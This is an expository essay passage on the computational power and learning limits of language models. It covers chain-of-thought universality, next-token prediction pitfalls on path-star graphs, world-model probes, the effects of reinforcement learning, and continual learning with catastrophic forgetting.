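The last row of the table relies on using the text as a computer's memory. The standard theoretical model of a computer is the *Turing machine*, which has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the rules use the machine's current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. A Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a computer can.

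A language model can't go back and change a token, so it can't use its text as a tape directly. Instead, it writes a log in which each token records what the machine did in one step. Suppose the head starts on square 0 and the model writes:

1. Write 1, move right.
2. Write 0, move right.
3. Write 1, move left.

To continue, the model needs the symbol now under the head. It first adds up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is on square 1. Then it searches the log for the last time the head was on that square, which was at step 2, when the machine wrote a 0. If the head had never been there, the model would read the symbol from the original input. Attention can do both the addition and the search, but Merrill and Sabharwal needed an extra trick for exact matching because attention computes averages instead of sums.

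The log never shrinks, so it wastes memory, and a real model's context window limits its length. This limit matters in practice, but a laptop's memory is limited too, and people still regard a laptop as a general-purpose computer.

Keeping a record also matters outside mathematics. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) give the example of objects that move out of view in a video. A model that has kept track of a ball's position and speed can easily predict where it will be next, but one that has lost track has to work through every collision since the ball was last visible. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why video generators often break the laws of physics.

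### From transformers to a single neuron

None of this requires a transformer. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, argued that much of the power of these models comes from the chain of thought and not from the particular network. His theoretical results used very simple predictors that take a weighted sum of the tokens so far and output a 1 if the sum is high enough. But a language model uses the same weights at every step, while his results allowed a different predictor for each one. That makes the task much easier because each step can have its own instruction.

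Magen, Joshi and Vardi removed this flaw in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026). They proved that a single artificial neuron, with the same weights at every step, can imitate any circuit of s gates by writing a number of tokens proportional to s². It can therefore do any calculation a Turing machine can do in polynomial time.

The neuron has only one weight for "the token three places back" and applies it at every step, but different gates need different weights. Magen and colleagues solved this problem by spacing the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. Suppose the neuron computes four gates at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 and writes zeros in between. Each distance from 1 to 6 then occurs between exactly one pair of gates. The weight for three places back affects only the connection from the gate at step 2 to the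 gate at step 5, and every other connection also has its own weight.

This neuron needs about as many weights as the circuit has connections, which can be hundreds of thousands for a circuit of a thousand gates. All its information about the circuit is in those weights. Magen and colleagues also found that learning them is practical from complete chains of thought but not from final answers alone, under a standard assumption in cryptography.

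*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses an actual language model, Meta's Llama 4, and a *Lag system*, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, a Lag system reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string according to a rule for that pair, and deletes the first symbol. The paper's system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, and can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape.

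They put the rules into Llama 4's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the input, and used an automated search to adjust the wording until the model applied all 1,857 correctly. A simple outer program shows the model two symbols at a time and adds its output to the string. This program always takes the most probable token, so the model responds the same way each time it sees the same pair. Checking each rule once is enough to show that the whole system can run any program without error. This test could establish an error rate of zero, unlike tests on open-ended work, because the model only ever sees 1,857 different inputs.

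Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with networks whose weights were random. They tried three kinds of network, including one based on attention, with 30 random starts each. For these networks they trained two small translators, one to turn each symbol into an input for the random network and one to turn the network's output back into a symbol. The translators handle symbols one at a time, so the random network still has to combine the two symbols in each rule. Once the networks were large enough, every run succeeded.

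They conclude that language models' reported failures at planning and reasoning can't be due to inherent computational limits, and that in principle the right prompt would fix them. This is true in a narrow sense, but in their demonstration the model only looks up rules, while a program in the input string supplies the algorithm. To get the model to prove a theorem this way, someone would first have to write a theorem prover and encode it as a string. Every step would then require a full run of Llama 4, when an ordinary chip can do the same step in a tiny fraction of a second.

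So writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a system from computing anything a computer can, and critics who say language models can't reason because they are autoregressive need a different argument. But this ability, called universality, is very weak evidence that language models can reach general intelligence. Random networks have it, and so does Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that change colour according to eight fixed rules, which nobody thinks is intelligent. If a computer can be intelligent at all, then a universal system can run an intelligent program, but someone or something has to find the program. Whether language models can run one in practice depends on what they learn in training, how reliably they carry it out over many steps, and how much computation the steps take.

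### Steps that more chips can't speed up

How long a problem takes to solve depends partly on whether the steps can happen at the same time. Liu and colleagues compare a large stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one very hard one. Both may take the same total work, but a thousand people can share the easy puzzles, whereas each number in the hard one depends on others that the solver has to find first. They propose that many important problems are like the hard puzzle, and that progress on them requires more steps in sequence as well as more total computation.

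Their clearest example is Rule 110. Each cell's colour in the next row depends on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours in the current row. Nobody knows a general method for finding a cell's colour after a million rows that is much faster than working out the rows in order. A fast parallel method would yield one for every problem in P, which most theorists believe is impossible.

The cup problem is parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition, because repeatedly combining the swaps in pairs reduces a thousand steps to ten. Li and colleagues, however, describe it as inherently serial. A network that can't solve it in one pass may need only a few more blocks. For Rule 110, the number of blocks would have to grow much faster, or the network would have to be impossibly wide.

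Faster chips have an advantage that extra chips don't, because a model can't compute a token until it has all the earlier ones. At 48 tokens a second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes 35 minutes. A chip ten times as fast finishes it in three and a half minutes. A thousand chips working separately can produce a thousand such chains in 35 minutes, but they can't finish any of them sooner. Splitting one model across several chips does speed up each token, since each chip has fewer weights to read, but the chips then spend more of their time waiting for one another.

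Liu and colleagues therefore call for processors that run each step faster and spend less time moving data, and mention Cerebras's chips as an example. They also cite Amdahl's law, which limits the gains from parallel hardware. If 5% of a job must run in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can make the whole job at most 20 times as fast.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is about the hardest cases of a problem. Most cases that come up in practice may have shortcuts, and a rough answer is often good enough. Some very hard problems are hard mainly because there are so many possibilities to check, and separate chips can share that work. When a model looks for a proof, extra chips let it try more approaches at once, and faster chips let it take each approach further. Liu and colleagues class mathematical questions in general as inherently serial, but that doesn't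 show how much of a mathematician's work is one long argument and how much is testing ideas that could be tested in parallel.

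## What training on the next token teaches

A network that could in principle run any program still needs training to find a useful one. A language model can therefore fail in two ways. It may have learned a skill but make a mistake while writing the answer, as in the compounding-error argument, or it may never have learned the skill. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics conflate these failures. A verifier can often help a model that is usually right about the next step reach a correct answer, but if the model is only guessing, rejecting its answer just leads to another guess.

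Their own criticism is that models can fail to learn some tasks because *teacher forcing*, the practice of giving a model the correct earlier tokens during training instead of its own predictions, reveals too much of the answer.

### A puzzle that is easy backwards

Their test is the *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. Suppose that one path runs 12, 5, 31, 8 and another runs 12, 40, 17, 26. The model sees the links in random order:

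31→8, 12→40, 5→31, 17→26, 12→5, 40→17

The input also includes the start, 12, and the goal, 8, and the model has to write the path between them. A person can work backwards from the goal, because only 31 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 31, and only 12 leads to 5. But the model has to write 5 before 31 and 8, so it must do the backward search before it writes the first step.

Under teacher forcing, the model is given 12 and 5 when it predicts 31, so it only has to find the link that starts with 5 and can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. A model that has learned the shortcut gets every token right except the first step, where it can only guess between 5 and 40. Its loss there is ln 2, or 0.69, and its average loss over the four tokens of the answer is only 0.17, even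 though half of the paths it generates lead to the wrong place.

Training on the first step could still teach the model to search backwards, but it provides very little signal. If the search takes four operations, and the model could do each of them in ten ways, there are 10,000 possible procedures. A procedure with three of the four operations correct predicts the first step no better than chance, so training doesn't reward the model for being nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right procedure grows exponentially with the number of operations.

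The researchers trained small transformers, the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 graphs. The models learned the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, even if the goal was elsewhere, as a model using the shortcut would.

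Two changes to the training helped. The first was to have the model write the path from the goal to the start, which made each step a simple lookup, and even the small models solved the task. The second, *teacherless training*, replaces the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless symbol, so the model has to work out the whole path from the question. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the end of the path before the beginning. Neither change altered the network, so the original failure came from the training and not from a limit on what the network can compute.

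### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same thing happens with stories. An author may have to decide on a character's past before writing the opening conflict, but a model can learn to write a plausible ending from the pages before it without learning to plan one.

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund of the University of Toronto doubts that the problem extends so far. Frydenlund reproduced the failure, then trained models to predict only the first step. They still failed, even though this left no shortcut to learn. The shortcut therefore causes the failure indirectly. It lets models predict the later steps without learning to find the path, so they can learn that only from the first step, which is too little. The random order of the links also made the task harder. When each path's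 links stayed together and the question came before the graph, every model learned the task.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) later found several ways of teaching the original task with ordinary next-token prediction. These include picking the goal from anywhere along the path instead of always from its end, training on paths of different lengths, and hiding some of the earlier tokens. All of them give the model easier versions of the same problem. For example, a goal two steps away teaches one step of backward search, which the model must repeat when the goal is five steps away.

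This weakens the conclusion about language models in general, because ordinary text is full of problems of different sizes. Arithmetic textbooks, for example, start with short sums. Frydenlund's methods show that next-token prediction can teach this kind of search, but none of them kept working as the graphs grew, so they don't show that it teaches the search well.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead a model can learn to search without seeing shorter paths first. They gave each model examples of a single path length, asked only for the first step and allowed no written reasoning. A small transformer learned to find a goal three steps from the start but not four, and making it bigger didn't help. This fits the earlier failures, since the shortest paths in those experiments had four steps. The vastly larger GPT-4o reached five steps after training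 on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-5.4 might do better with training, but outsiders can't train it this way.

These figures are generous, since Xu and colleagues counted a length as solved if a model did detectably better than chance with at least one number of paths. Even so, a great deal of scaling added only a few steps. The models' difficulty was mostly in discovering a search strategy during training. Models trained on five-step paths could also solve some paths of up to eight steps, whereas models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Earlier work had shown that small transformers can search at least 15 steps ahead if their training mixes short and long problems. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the backward search before answering, it could handle 20 steps, the most they tried, after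 only 20 updates to its weights.

Changing the training objective also helps. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next two tokens at once but had them write one token at a time when tested. On a graph with two five-node paths, these models scored 100% after half a million examples. Models trained to predict only one token stayed at 50% however much data they got. Both groups wrote one token at a time when tested, so writing that way can't have been what kept the second group from planning.

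In a second test, Huang and colleagues used graphs that branch at every node, so that looking up a single link no longer gives the answer. Next-token training began to work on these graphs and improved with more data and bigger models, but it still trailed the alternatives in most settings. The gap varied widely by task. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to hit a target, next-token training scored 60% and the best alternative 65%. On logic puzzles that require a consistent set of true and false values, next-token training scored 10% and the best alternative 87%.

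### Learning slowly instead of not at all

Bachmann and Nagarajan's result is about finding one right answer. A later paper, *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is about tasks with many good answers, such as inventing puns. Someone who asks "What shoes do spies wear?" already has the answer, "sneakers", in mind, although it comes last. The paper reduces this to a graph in which each "parent" has many "children", and the model has to write two children and then the parent they share.

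The easy way to do this is to choose the parent first, because a model then has to learn only 50 links for a parent with 50 children. But teacher forcing gives the model both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up what they have in common and doesn't need to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn which child can follow which, and 50 children make 2,450 ordered pairs.

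Nagarajan and colleagues scored models on the share of their answers that were valid, new and different from one another. Training a model with two billion weights to predict several tokens together raised the score nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks. The models trained on the next token mostly failed by repeating examples from their training data. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to inefficient use of data, unlike the complete failure on path-star graphs, and expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. When they tried multi-token training on summarizing news articles, larger models wrote only slightly more varied summaries, and on one of the two collections the gain didn't always appear. They make no claim about models that reason in writing or learn by reinforcement.

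Next-token training biases a model towards whatever it can learn from the preceding words. This bias is most harmful when the answer has to be planned backwards, the training data contain no easier cases, and the model isn't allowed to write anything down before answering. Few tasks outside a laboratory meet all three conditions. Inventing something new may come close, because people seldom record the ideas they considered and dropped.

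### What a low loss guarantees

A mathematical result also supports next-token training. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) ask whether a model trained only to predict the next token can produce coherent longer passages. They imagine an observer, a small neural network, that reads the beginning of a real document followed by k tokens from either the document or the model. The observer flags the tokens if it classifies them as the model's. If it flags 30% of the model's continuations and 20% of the real ones, its advantage is the difference, 0.1.

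The theorem holds for any length k, any limits on the observer's size and running time, and any advantage above zero. Minimising the next-token loss on a large enough network yields a model whose length-k continuations no observer within those limits can distinguish from real text with more than the chosen advantage. The required network size grows with k and the observer's size, but only as a fixed power of each, and doesn't depend on document length.

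The proof turns any successful observer into a way of improving the model. Take an observer with an advantage of 0.1 on passages of 100 tokens. Lowering the probability of every continuation it flags by about 10%, and rescaling the rest, brings the model closer to real text. If a is the advantage, the average loss per token falls by at least

a²/4k = 0.01/400 = 0.000025

A slightly larger network could include the observer and make this correction itself. So if training the larger network doesn't lower the loss by that much, no such observer exists. This holds whatever the observer looks for, whether grammar, consistent names or valid algebra. Since the loss can't keep falling forever, a slightly larger network would do much better at only a limited number of sizes. A developer who picks a size at random from a wide enough range has at least a 90% chance of avoiding them.

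This is a stronger argument for prediction than the detective novel because it establishes exactly what a low loss implies. It also shows how low the loss must be. A difference of 0.000025 in average loss could make a model produce noticeably wrong passages, and that is about how much naming the culprit lowered the average loss over a novel of 100,000 tokens.

The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real models. It applies to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time into a working memory, and not to transformers. It assumes training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which no practical method guarantees. The observer also starts from a real document each time, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a model that has been continuing its own text for hours. The network's size grows modestly with k, but the bound on the number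 of steps it may run grows faster than exponentially.

Factoring, which Yudkowsky also used as an example, shows why this allowance for time matters. Cao and Vempala accept that a language model can't factor large enough numbers if factoring is as hard as most experts believe. Yet a small observer could catch a wrong answer by multiplying the factors. The theorem presumably still holds because it allows the model as much time as factoring takes, so in practice it guarantees much less than perfect reasoning over long passages.

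The theorem doesn't contradict the path-star experiments either. A simple observer can check whether a path ends at the goal, and about half the time it would catch a model that uses the shortcut. The model's loss must therefore be above the minimum, as its loss of 0.69 on the first step confirms. Cao and Vempala describe the model with the lowest loss, and Bachmann and Nagarajan show that training can stop well short of it. On this evidence, next-token prediction sets a good enough target, but we don't yet know how often training reaches it.

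Even a perfect loss would not fully determine what a model represents internally. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, considers models that reason by feeding their internal state back in without writing a token. Hong constructs a mathematical example, not a trained model, in which the internal state has two parts and only one affects the next token. The model predicts every token as well as possible, but when it runs its internal state forward without new text, the error in the other part grows with every step. Good predictions alone therefore can't show whether a model has an accurate internal picture of the world, so researchers have to examine its internal state too.

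### Looking for a world model

The best-known search used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. The model never saw a board or the rules, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal. Memorization couldn't explain this, because the model did nearly as well when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

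They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to read the positions of the pieces from the transformer's internal numbers. It got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. So the researchers changed the internal numbers until the probe read a different board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence because it shows that the model uses the information the probe found.

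Othello is an easy case because its rules are exact and the board determines which moves are legal. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a harder one in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains such orbits with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything similar, the researchers gave it a little extra training to predict the forces, which it did badly. The formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

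When Vafa and colleagues applied their method to a model trained on Othello, they found that the model tended to treat two different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is roughly what the training objective rewards, since the correct prediction is the same for both boards. The two Othello studies can both be right, because a model can use a representation for the task it was trained on without that representation carrying over to a new task. Changing the model's internal numbers tests whether it uses the representation, and extra training on a new task tests whether the representation carries over.

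The orbit experiment is a serious problem for the claim that predicting something well requires understanding the process that produced it. Astronomers before Newton also predicted the planets well without knowing about gravity. But the model was small and saw only positions. Language models train on physics textbooks too and can state Newton's law, although the large ones Vafa and colleagues tried also failed to recover it from examples of the forces. The experiment is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law, but weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text that explains one.

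Direct evidence of planning also comes from a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that respond to recognisable things, such as a particular word. The first line of one poem was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, parts that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the original network, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", the line led up to "green" and no longer rhymed.

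So a model that writes one token at a time can choose a later word and then write towards it, which refutes the claim that such models never look beyond the next token. Next-token training can teach this because choosing a good rhyme in advance also makes the words leading up to it easier to predict. But the example covers one line of verse, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. How often models plan like this, and how far ahead, remains unknown. The star-graph results suggest that models don't plan very far ahead unless they can write the plan down.

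### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning removes the specific flaw that Bachmann and Nagarajan found, because the model is not given the correct earlier tokens during training. The model may also write a chain of thought before answering, which it could use to trace the path backwards.

It will learn to do so only if it sometimes tries, because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never gives. In Frydenlund's experiments, small models trained to list the nodes of the right path in any order before answering never learned to list them backwards, which would have made the task easy. A model trained on many human solutions is more likely to try working backwards, so what reinforcement learning can achieve depends on what the model has already learned from prediction.

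Yang Yue and colleagues tested how strong this dependence is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and gave both versions many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

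1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two halves, and the original model solves each problem in the first half 40% of the time and each problem in the second half 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the 40% to 90% but lowers the 1% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the score rises from about 20% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves about 96% of the problems and the trained model solves 50%.

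Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Given 128 attempts at each problem in one set, a model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems before the training than after it. With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers also read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the original models had usually produced at least one sound argument. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of solutions it tries. Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one did extend its range.

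Later work found exceptions. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code, for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than usual. The original model failed some of the puzzles however many attempts it got, while the trained one solved them reliably. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the model could already do, the training narrowed its range, as Yue and colleagues had found. The two studies differ mainly on what reinforcement learning can do with more time and less familiar tasks.

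In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, giving each a meaningless name so that the model couldn't have met it before. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to apply two operations in a row. It learned to do this with pairs it hadn't practised, and could also chain more than two. Next-token training on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. In this case reinforcement learning taught the model a new, general skill, although every operation it combined came from the earlier training.

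The many-attempts test also has a limit. Every token has some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts a model could produce any text, including a correct proof of anything provable. The claim that the original model could already do something is therefore meaningful only for a number of attempts that somebody could actually make. If a proof depends on 20 decisions and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so nobody would ever see it produce the proof. If training raises the 10% to 90%, the model succeeds about one time in eight.

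## Whether a model with fixed weights can be generally intelligent

Developers normally finish reinforcement learning before they release a model, so every conversation starts from the same weights. A person in a new job, by contrast, gets better at it over months. Many people therefore think general intelligence requires *continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities.

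Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, made this argument most clearly in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts and pick out good clips, and rated their work five out of ten. The bigger problem was that they didn't improve, while his human editors kept getting better by noticing small things. He compares writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes notes on what went wrong for the next beginner to read before trying. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes get. Sutton has a similar view of skill, which is why he demands that a system keep learning on the job.

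Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten several paragraphs, but it had lost what it learned by the next session. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. Sutskever also sees the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

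*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with fixed weights to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new long-term memories. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient, kept a normal IQ after the operation that caused his amnesia, but he could never have held an ordinary job. Fixed weights may likewise matter little if general intelligence means reasoning well about whatever is at hand, but a great deal if it means doing a person's work. The comparison slightly understates the models' limitation, though, because Molaison got better at drawing in a mirror from one day to the next, without remembering that he had practised.

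### Learning from the context

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that broad training, combined with what a model learns from its context, "may just be enough" for systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also saw a good chance that somebody would solve continual learning within a year or two.

*In-context learning* needs no change to the weights. Suppose a prompt contains twenty of a shop's past refund decisions, followed by a new request. Attention lets the model draw on the earlier decisions as it writes, so it can apply a rule that nobody stated, such as accepting late returns from regular customers. The model retains every word of the examples, but only while they stay in the context.

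Amodei pointed out that a million tokens can hold days of human learning. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to get through that much. At that rate, six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, would come to about 20 million tokens. This is only a rough guide, because much of what a person takes in at work is neither text nor worth keeping.

Longer contexts also take a lot of memory. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the cache of intermediate results takes up about a third of a megabyte per token. For one user, a million tokens need about 330 gigabytes, more than four H100 chips can hold, and 20 million need 6.6 terabytes. Amodei called this an engineering problem, not a research problem. Patel replied that contexts had grown from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but not much since, and that models use very long ones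 less well. Epoch AI, by contrast, reports that context lengths are growing 30-fold a year. Going from 128,000 tokens to a million is an eightfold increase, so Patel and Epoch AI are not describing the same trend.

Amodei's best example was programming. A new employee might need six months to understand a large codebase, while a model can read it into its context and start work. He said that users of Anthropic's coding tool rarely complain that it lacks experience at their company. Patel thought programming was a special case because the code records so much of what a programmer needs to know. A video editor has no similar record of what an audience likes. Amodei expected a capable model to learn those preferences by studying past edits and asking the staff. This would help with preferences that someone can put into words or infer from examples.

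### Keeping notes

At the end of a session, the model can write a summary or save a file of facts. At the start of the next one, the software loads these notes or searches a larger collection for relevant passages. Storage is cheap, and a person can read and correct the notes. But the model has to select what to record before it is clear what later sessions will require, and every note it rereads takes up part of the context.

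Patel saw this go wrong with Claude Code, which shortens long sessions into summaries. It would undo an improvement they had worked hard to find because the summary left out the reason for it. In August 2026 he still thought that an AI that could carry only notes from one session to the next couldn't do whole jobs as competently as people.

His saxophone example overstates the problem, because the model that reads the notes is more like an accomplished musician joining an unfamiliar band than like a beginner. A page about how the band plays can help that musician a lot, but it won't replace months of rehearsal if what matters is hard to describe.

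### Training on the task at hand

*Test-time training* updates a model's weights for a particular input, such as a puzzle from the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the empty areas enclosed by green lines yellow. Software rotates, flips and resizes the few examples to make many more, and trains the model on them. After the model answers, the software usually undoes the weight changes.

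Training all the weights for each puzzle would be expensive, so researchers often leave them alone and train a *low-rank adapter*. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The restriction is that the adapter can only change W in 16 independent directions.

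In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. Given a passage, the model lists its implications and trains an adapter on them, then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best answers. The original model, with seven billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5%, while training on the model's own implications raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the score reached 47%, slightly higher than when the model trained on implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

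Zweiger and colleagues also let a model with one billion weights choose the variations and training settings for ARC puzzles. The model solved none from the examples alone. When it trained itself, 20% of its attempts succeeded before reinforcement learning had taught it to choose well, and 72.5% succeeded afterwards. The test used only eight puzzles, picked because test-time training could solve them, so the result is weak evidence about ARC as a whole, but it shows that a model can learn to direct its own training. Each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than adding a few sentences to a prompt.

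*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses similar updates as a substitute for a long context. The model keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads and compresses the text into its weights, so the time per token stays the same however much it has read. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention.

### Why new learning damages old learning

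A system that discards its updates doesn't get better at a job. If it keeps them, it risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages earlier abilities. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its answer to the input (x₁, x₂) is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

With both weights at 1, the network correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 3 for (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this output, so training raises w₁ to 3. The network now gets (1, 0) right, but its output for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

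The network could have answered both questions correctly with weights of 3 and −1. Training on both questions together would find these weights, but training on the new one alone doesn't account for errors on the old one.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a language model with four billion weights twenty invented facts, including one about a metal that melts when it gets cold. They taught the facts one after another, merging each update into the weights before the next. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, such as questions, scenarios and contrasts with common knowledge, it correctly answered 46%. The original model got 91% with the relevant fact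 in its prompt, but its answers were marked more leniently.

Retention depended almost entirely on how the researchers taught the later facts. When they taught ten later facts by repetition, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of the questions about an earlier fact. When they used varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. How the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. Even when a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in the statement's log-probability from training. Forgetting here therefore seems to be partly a loss of access, which may be easier to repair than erasure.

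Larger models may do better, and most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew. But a new employee hears about twenty facts in the first hour, and even the best method lost more than half of that number. SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones, though its performance didn't collapse.

Researchers have had more success with *self-distillation*, in which a model acts as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give a demonstration of the task to the teacher copy but not the student copy. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Shenfeld and colleagues report that one model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at any. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that a model forgot less,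 for the amount it learned, than with a standard reinforcement learning method.

These results don't fit well with those of O'Neill and colleagues, who tested a similar method. Students trained on their own answers retained 27% to 31%, compared with 13% for students trained on the teacher's answers and 46% for direct training on varied examples. Self-distillation doesn't yet look like a general solution. It may suit skills better than isolated facts, or its advantage may depend on the quality of the training examples in the method it is compared with.

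Behrouz and colleagues change the network as well as the training. Their system, Hope, has blocks of weights that keep updating during use, some quickly to adapt and others slowly to keep information for longer. In one test, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model relying on its context lost most of what it had learned, while the version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as a model that had learned only one language.

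The evidence comes from fairly small models, with at most eight billion weights, and covers periods much shorter than a job lasts. Compressing text into weights also loses detail. In a test of finding the right item among several in a 16,000-token text, a version of Hope without ordinary attention scored 14.8%, compared with 61.4% for a transformer. A version that kept attention did about as well as the transformer. Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting isn't "solved", because a network of limited size has to lose some information to make room for more.

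### Retraining, and who pays for it

Developers can already update a model by training it on old and new material together, as in the two-weight example. This can preserve old abilities, but it is slow and expensive. Repeating Llama 3's training to add a million new tokens would mean processing 15 million old tokens for every new one. In practice, a developer would continue training the existing weights on the new text mixed with a sample of the old.

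In a comment under Patel's 2025 essay, a co-author of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, suggested that companies could do this every week and eventually every day, with more and more data from real work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, added that learning on the job resembles reinforcement learning, since people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Current models need more attempts than people and are worse at judging their own work. Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree. Steady progress on both fits that view, but O'Neill's results suggest that forgetting is a separate problem.

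Retraining one shared model spreads useful lessons to all its users, but would not normally teach it how a particular office works. It also could let a malicious user teach the model something harmful, and it makes safety tests before release less informative. If each customer has a separate set of weights, neither the lessons nor the risk is shared, but the model costs far more to run. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) that a large model makes full use of its chips only when it generates more than 2,400 texts at once with the same weights. A big company might have that much work, but one person with private weights could pay over 100 times as much for the same computation.

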